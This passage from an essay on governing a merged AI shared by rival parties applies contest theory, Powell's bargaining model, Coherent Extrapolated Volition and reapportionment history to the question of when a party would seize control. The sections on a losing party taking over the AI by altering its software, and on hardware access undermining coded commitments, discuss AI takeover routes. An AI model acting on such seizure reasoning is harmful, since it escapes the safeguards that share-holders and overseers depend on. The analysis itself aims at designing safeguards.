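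Seats can be split among rivals. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, study rivals who divide a prize in proportion to their spending. Together, n rivals still spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value if every part of it is worth the same to them. If the first few seats matter more than later ones, their total spending can exceed the value of a small prize but fall far below the value of a large one. This may help explain why lobbyists often spend very little compared with what is at stake, which is known as the "Tullock paradox".

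People in laboratory experiments usually spend more than the model predicts. In the first such experiment, pairs of people competed for $8, and each person spent an average of $2.24 instead of the predicted $2. Across 30 experiments that Sheremeta reviewed, the median overspending was 72 percent. In one of them, more than 40 percent of participants spent money to win a prize of zero, apparently because they liked winning. Others made mistakes or wanted to finish ahead of their rivals. Software delegates might not enjoy winning for its own sake, but a delegate whose values are opposed to a rival's has an interest in the rival's losses. The two-thirds figure is better as evidence that rivals have a reason to waste resources than as an estimate of how much they would waste.

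The timing of the contest also affects how much rivals spend on it. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that when rivals move one after another, even a few of them together spend almost as much as the prize is worth. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals who fight a series of battles always spend less in total than the prize is worth, but the upper limit it finds on their spending gets closer to the prize's full value as the shortest possible contest gets longer.

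Settling the shares permanently would not avoid most of this waste. Suppose three equal parties compete for ten seats. If the result is permanent, the prize is worth 100, and together they waste about 67 at once competing for it. If they compete again every period, each prize is worth only 10 and they waste about 6.7 each time, which also has a present value of 67. Permanent shares move the whole fight to the founding, and the parties may already have been arming before the merger. Frequent revision spreads the same waste over time, but the stakes in each round are too small to justify a desperate gamble.

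### The party about to lose

A contest for seats wastes resources but leaves the merged AI in place. A party that expects to lose badly might try to seize control instead. Powell explains why this can happen even when both sides know they would be better off with a deal.

Suppose A has 60 percent of the seats, and a revision next period will cut its share permanently to 30 percent. B will have the rest. A could try to seize the AI now. It would succeed with probability 0.6, but the fight would destroy a fifth of all future value. A stream of 100 per period is worth 1,000, so the seizure is worth

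0.6 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 480

B would like to buy A off. The most it can give A immediately is the whole of the present period, worth 100. From then on, A will get 30 per period, which is worth 300 from next period and 270 today. By staying, A gets at most

100 + 0.9 × 300 = 370

So A attacks. Both parties would have done better with a permanent split of 55 to 45, worth 550 to A and 450 to B, than with the fight, which gives them an expected 480 and 320. B would gladly promise that split now, but once it holds 70 percent of the seats, it will have no reason to keep the promise and A will have no way to enforce it. If A's share were going to fall only to 50 percent, staying could be worth 100 + 0.9 × 500 = 550, and A would have no motive to attack. That motive exists only if A's share will fall below about 42 percent.

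Powell's general condition for a fight compares two quantities:

0.9 × (what B can secure next period) − (what B can secure now) > total value − (what A and B can secure now by fighting)

The left side measures how far power is about to shift, and the right side measures how much a fight would destroy. In the first case, the shift is 0.9 × 700 − 320 = 310 and the loss from fighting is 1,000 − 800 = 200, so A attacks. If A keeps 50 percent, the shift is only 130, which is less than the loss.

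Takeovers that destroy little are therefore dangerous. Wars destroy cities, but taking over a merged AI by altering its software might destroy very little. If the takeover destroyed only 5 percent of the value, it would be worth 570 to A, and A would attack even if its share would otherwise fall only to 50 percent.

The parties in Powell's model know everything about each other and still fight, because B cannot commit now to how it will act later. Many theories of war attribute it to uncertainty about the other side's strength or resolve, and AIs that could read each other's code might remove much of that uncertainty. But reading B's code would solve the commitment problem only if the code also prevented B from using its new seats to take more.

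The speed of the shift also matters. Powell describes a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that also gives them military strength. If each small concession makes the rising state only slightly stronger, the other state keeps giving way and they never fight. If the next piece of land contains a mountain pass that would suddenly make the rising state much stronger, the other state may fight to keep it. Powell shows that when a war destroys a fifth of the value, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points in the chance of victory is sure to cause one.

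Under majority rule, a party that rises from 50 of 100 seats to 51 no longer needs anyone's agreement, so its rivals have reason to fight over that seat even if they would have given up the previous ten peacefully. Proportional chances voting has no threshold at which one more seat gives a party full control.

Guarding shares can also use up so many resources that fighting to take everything looks better. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Suppose two equal parties compete for the whole allocation in every period. By Tullock's formula, they use up 50 of every 100 units competing, which leaves each with 25 per period, or 250 in total. A single fight that gives each party an even chance of seizing everything, but destroys a fifth of the value, is worth 400 to each.

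### A founding rule that nobody needs to fight over

The first allocation may be the largest prize, so some proposals try to make it not worth fighting over. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a superintelligent AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agreed. One of the proposal's stated aims is to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", which is the rule the AI starts with. Yudkowsky adds that the programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else.

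The argument begins with Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Other people might also like to own it, but Yudkowsky would delete their names from any advice they gave. That leaves a proposal to give the world to somebody who demands it, which nobody else has a reason to support.

In another thought experiment, you advise terrorists who are building such an AI and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. You would tell them not to trust their present opinions, and to consult the considered wishes of the whole world instead of their own group's. They would give you the same advice. Yudkowsky concludes that both sides should follow it, but says he does not know whether cautious projects would still have something to fight over.

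Deleting the names from a proposed rule works best as a test among people who think they might be wrong. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no such doubts and would gain nothing from it. The test is also weak when everybody knows who would benefit. For example, the party with the most computing power will propose setting shares in proportion to computing power, because that rule favors it without naming it.

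Yudkowsky's AI would also weigh how strong and clear a wish is, not just how many people hold it. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might block a weak and confused one held by 60 percent, so the method for measuring strength would affect everyone's influence. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the proposal as based on the wishes of humans who currently exist, which at least removes any gain from creating more supporters later.

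In the essay, Yudkowsky also objects to a permanent parliament. He would accept compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for changing them. If a system requires compromise on everything, its members can't remove that requirement without compromising on how to remove it. The starting rule should therefore let a strong enough agreement replace it entirely. But anything able to replace the rule is also worth capturing, so the majority needed for amendments matters a great deal.

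Equal shares are a simpler way to avoid a fight over shares at the founding. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who need to agree often settle on an option that stands out, now called a focal point. Equal division stands out because there is only one way to do it, and a party that demands more has to explain why. Any of the countless unequal divisions would invite a rival proposal that is slightly better for somebody.

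The US Senate suggests that this can last. Every state has two senators, and the Constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote without its consent. The states have kept equal votes even though the population ratio between the largest and smallest grew from about 13 to 1 in 1790 to almost 70 to 1 in 2020. Americans fought over membership instead. Before the Civil War, Congress often paired the admission of slave and free states, as it did with Missouri and Maine, because each new state brought two votes.

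Equal shares would need a fixed list of parties for the same reason, and they would still fail if some parties could do better by leaving.

### Seats in the US House

The history of the House of Representatives shows what can happen when shares are supposed to change. After the 1910 census, Congress enlarged the House so that no state lost a seat. After the 1920 census, the House declined to grow again and passed a bill that would have taken seats from eleven states. The Senate never voted on it. Members from rural areas objected to the count itself, arguing that a January census had missed farm workers and that wartime jobs had drawn people to the cities only temporarily. Elections through 1930 used shares based on the 1910 census. When new shares applied in 1932, California went from 11 seats to 20.

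This fits only part of the theory. The states that expected to lose did resist, and they challenged the data as well as the bill. But they did not need to seize anything, because the old shares stayed in force until Congress acted. Most of them also stood to lose only a seat or two, a tiny loss compared with the harm of breaking up the country.

The 1929 law that made reallocation automatic has worked in every decade since. It sets how many seats each state gets but leaves the states to draw the districts, so politicians could still fight over where the lines went.

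In 2025 President Trump urged Republican states to redraw their districts mid-decade to protect the party's narrow majority. Only two states had done this for partisan advantage since 1970. Texas went first, and California's voters then approved a map favouring Democrats to replace one drawn by an independent commission. By June 2026, according to ABC News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026), Republicans hoped to gain as many as 16 seats from new maps in eight states, and Democrats hoped to gain up to six from new maps in two states. About two in five Americans lived in a state with new districts.

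The gains were much smaller than the parties had hoped. Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 seats in November. *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Republicans lost all nine of their redrawn districts that forecasters had rated as toss-ups or leaning or likely Democratic. A party that spreads its voters thinly over more districts can lose many of those districts at once if opinion turns against it. Even so, *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026) estimates that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the old maps.

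This is close to what the contest model predicts. One side's attempt to gain seats provoked the other, and some of their efforts cancelled out. Some of the harm fell on others. Kosuke Imai, a political scientist quoted by Cameron, says that gerrymandering reduces electoral competition even when the party behind it loses seats. The contest is continuing. Maryland's voters approved an amendment in November 2026 that allows a new map for 2028, and New York's legislature has taken the first step towards one.

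But the fight did not spread everywhere. Republicans in Kansas and Democrats in Illinois turned down their parties' requests, and state senates in Indiana, South Carolina and Maryland stopped maps that the lower houses had passed. Several Indiana senators who voted no then lost their primaries to Trump-backed challengers. New Jersey's governor dropped the idea after seeing the election results. Restraint and fear of failure can limit a fight over shares, though people who show restraint may be punished for it.

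Courts and voters also overruled some of the politicians. Virginia's highest court struck down a plan that voters had approved, and Missouri's voters rejected their legislature's map. No one could overrule the delegates in a merged AI unless the founders had created an outside body to do so.

### Shares that never change

Britain's House of Commons shows the opposite danger. In 1830, its seats still reflected where people and wealth had been centuries earlier. Old Sarum, a hill with almost no residents, elected two members. So did Dunwich, most of which had fallen into the sea. Manchester, one of the largest industrial towns in the world, had no members of its own. Critics called the tiny constituencies rotten boroughs, and rich patrons controlled many of them.

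The House of Lords rejected a reform bill in October 1831, and riots broke out in Nottingham, Derby and Bristol. When the Lords obstructed another bill the next May, reformers threatened to stop paying taxes and urged people to withdraw their gold from the Bank of England. The Lords gave way after the king agreed to appoint enough new peers to outvote them. The Reform Act of 1832 took both members from 56 boroughs and gave seats to Manchester, Birmingham and other growing towns. The old shares of seats lasted until people with new economic power but no say in parliament began to withdraw their cooperation and the threat became serious.

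Powell's model gives a rough idea of how far shares can drift from power before somebody prefers to fight. If A would win a fight with probability p, and the fight would destroy a fraction d of the value, both sides prefer peace as long as A's share is between

p(1 − d) and p(1 − d) + d

With p at 0.6 and d at 0.2, A's share can be anywhere from 48 to 68 percent. This range is as wide as d, the fraction of the total value that fighting would destroy. Shares therefore don't need to follow every change in power, but they must eventually change if power keeps shifting. The range is narrower where parties can leave with little loss.

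Parties can also compensate those who lose from a change. When Britain and Ireland merged their parliaments in 1801, the government paid £15,000 for each Irish borough that lost its representation. The borough owners received the money straight away, so they did not have to trust the new parliament's promises in return for giving up a lasting privilege. The Reform Act of 1832 offered no compensation. A merged AI could similarly give a party whose share is shrinking computing time or territory to control outright, although compensating for a large and lasting loss could take more than one period's output.

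### Safeguards

A guaranteed minimum share makes the prize smaller. If each of three parties always keeps at least 25 of the 100 seats, only 25 seats are open to competition. Under proportional chances voting, those 25 seats are worth 250, compared with 1,000 for all 100. Three equal rivals would use up resources worth about 167 competing for them, instead of 667. Good compromises also make the prize smaller, because a party then loses less when its share falls.

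A guaranteed minimum can also deter a party that expects to lose from seizing control, but only if it is high enough. In the example with A and B, a guarantee of 25 percent would not stop A, which needs about 42 percent. It would be enough to stop a party whose chance of seizing control was no higher than about 40 percent. Founders who want to prevent a seizure must therefore guarantee more to the parties most able to carry one out. This again rewards bargaining power, and it would give parties a reason to exaggerate their ability to seize control.

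A guarantee for A is also a limit on B. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state does not calm a declining one by limiting its own future power, as states do when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. B could accept a permanent cap of 58 percent on its share. States may find such a promise hard to enforce, but a merged AI could build it into its code. The promise would be credible only if B could not later use its seats or its hardware access to change the code.

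Founders could also cap how much a share may fall in one period. The next table assumes that A's share falls steadily from 60 percent to 30. As before, B gives A the whole of the present period, and A gets 480 if it attacks.

| Largest fall per period | Periods until A reaches 30 percent | Most that A can get by staying |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 1 | 370 |
| 10 points | 3 | 396 |
| 5 points | 6 | 429 |
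| 3 points | 10 | 464 |
| 2 points | 15 | 497 |
| 1 point | 30 | 554 |

Only the last two caps are slow enough, and they work only if A's ability to seize control declines along with its share. If A still had a 60 percent chance of success after two periods, then under the 2-point cap the most it could get by staying would already have dropped below 480. *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation on why states fail to avoid war, likewise finds that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause a preventive war. A very slow cap can also leave shares far behind real power, as in Britain before 1832.

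Delaying a revision has a similar weakness. If A kept its 60 percent for five more periods before falling to 30, staying now could be worth about 481, just enough to prevent an immediate attack. But in the last period before the change, A would face the original choice between 370 for staying and 480 for attacking, and it would have had five periods to prepare.

Delay is more useful for reducing competition over the rules. A permanent gain of ten seats is worth 100 if it starts now but only about 12 if it starts in 20 periods. The parties would have less reason to fight over the delayed gain, and might not know which of them it would benefit by then. Delay would have less effect on very patient AIs, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the delayed gain keeps more than four-fifths of its value.

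A formula fixed in advance prevents stalling, but it does not make a sudden fall safer. If A can see that the next census will halve its share, it has the same reason to attack as if its rivals had voted for the cut. A formula therefore works better with a cap on each change and a minimum share, provided the cap lets shares keep up with lasting changes in power.

The formula also has to cover everything that determines influence. The American formula fixed the number of seats per state but left the district lines open to manipulation. The formula must also rule out extra revisions. Missouri's constitution requires the legislature to redraw congressional districts after each census, and opponents of the 2025 map argued that the legislature therefore could not redraw them at other times. The state's Supreme Court disagreed, four to three, because nothing in the constitution prohibited additional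 redrawing.
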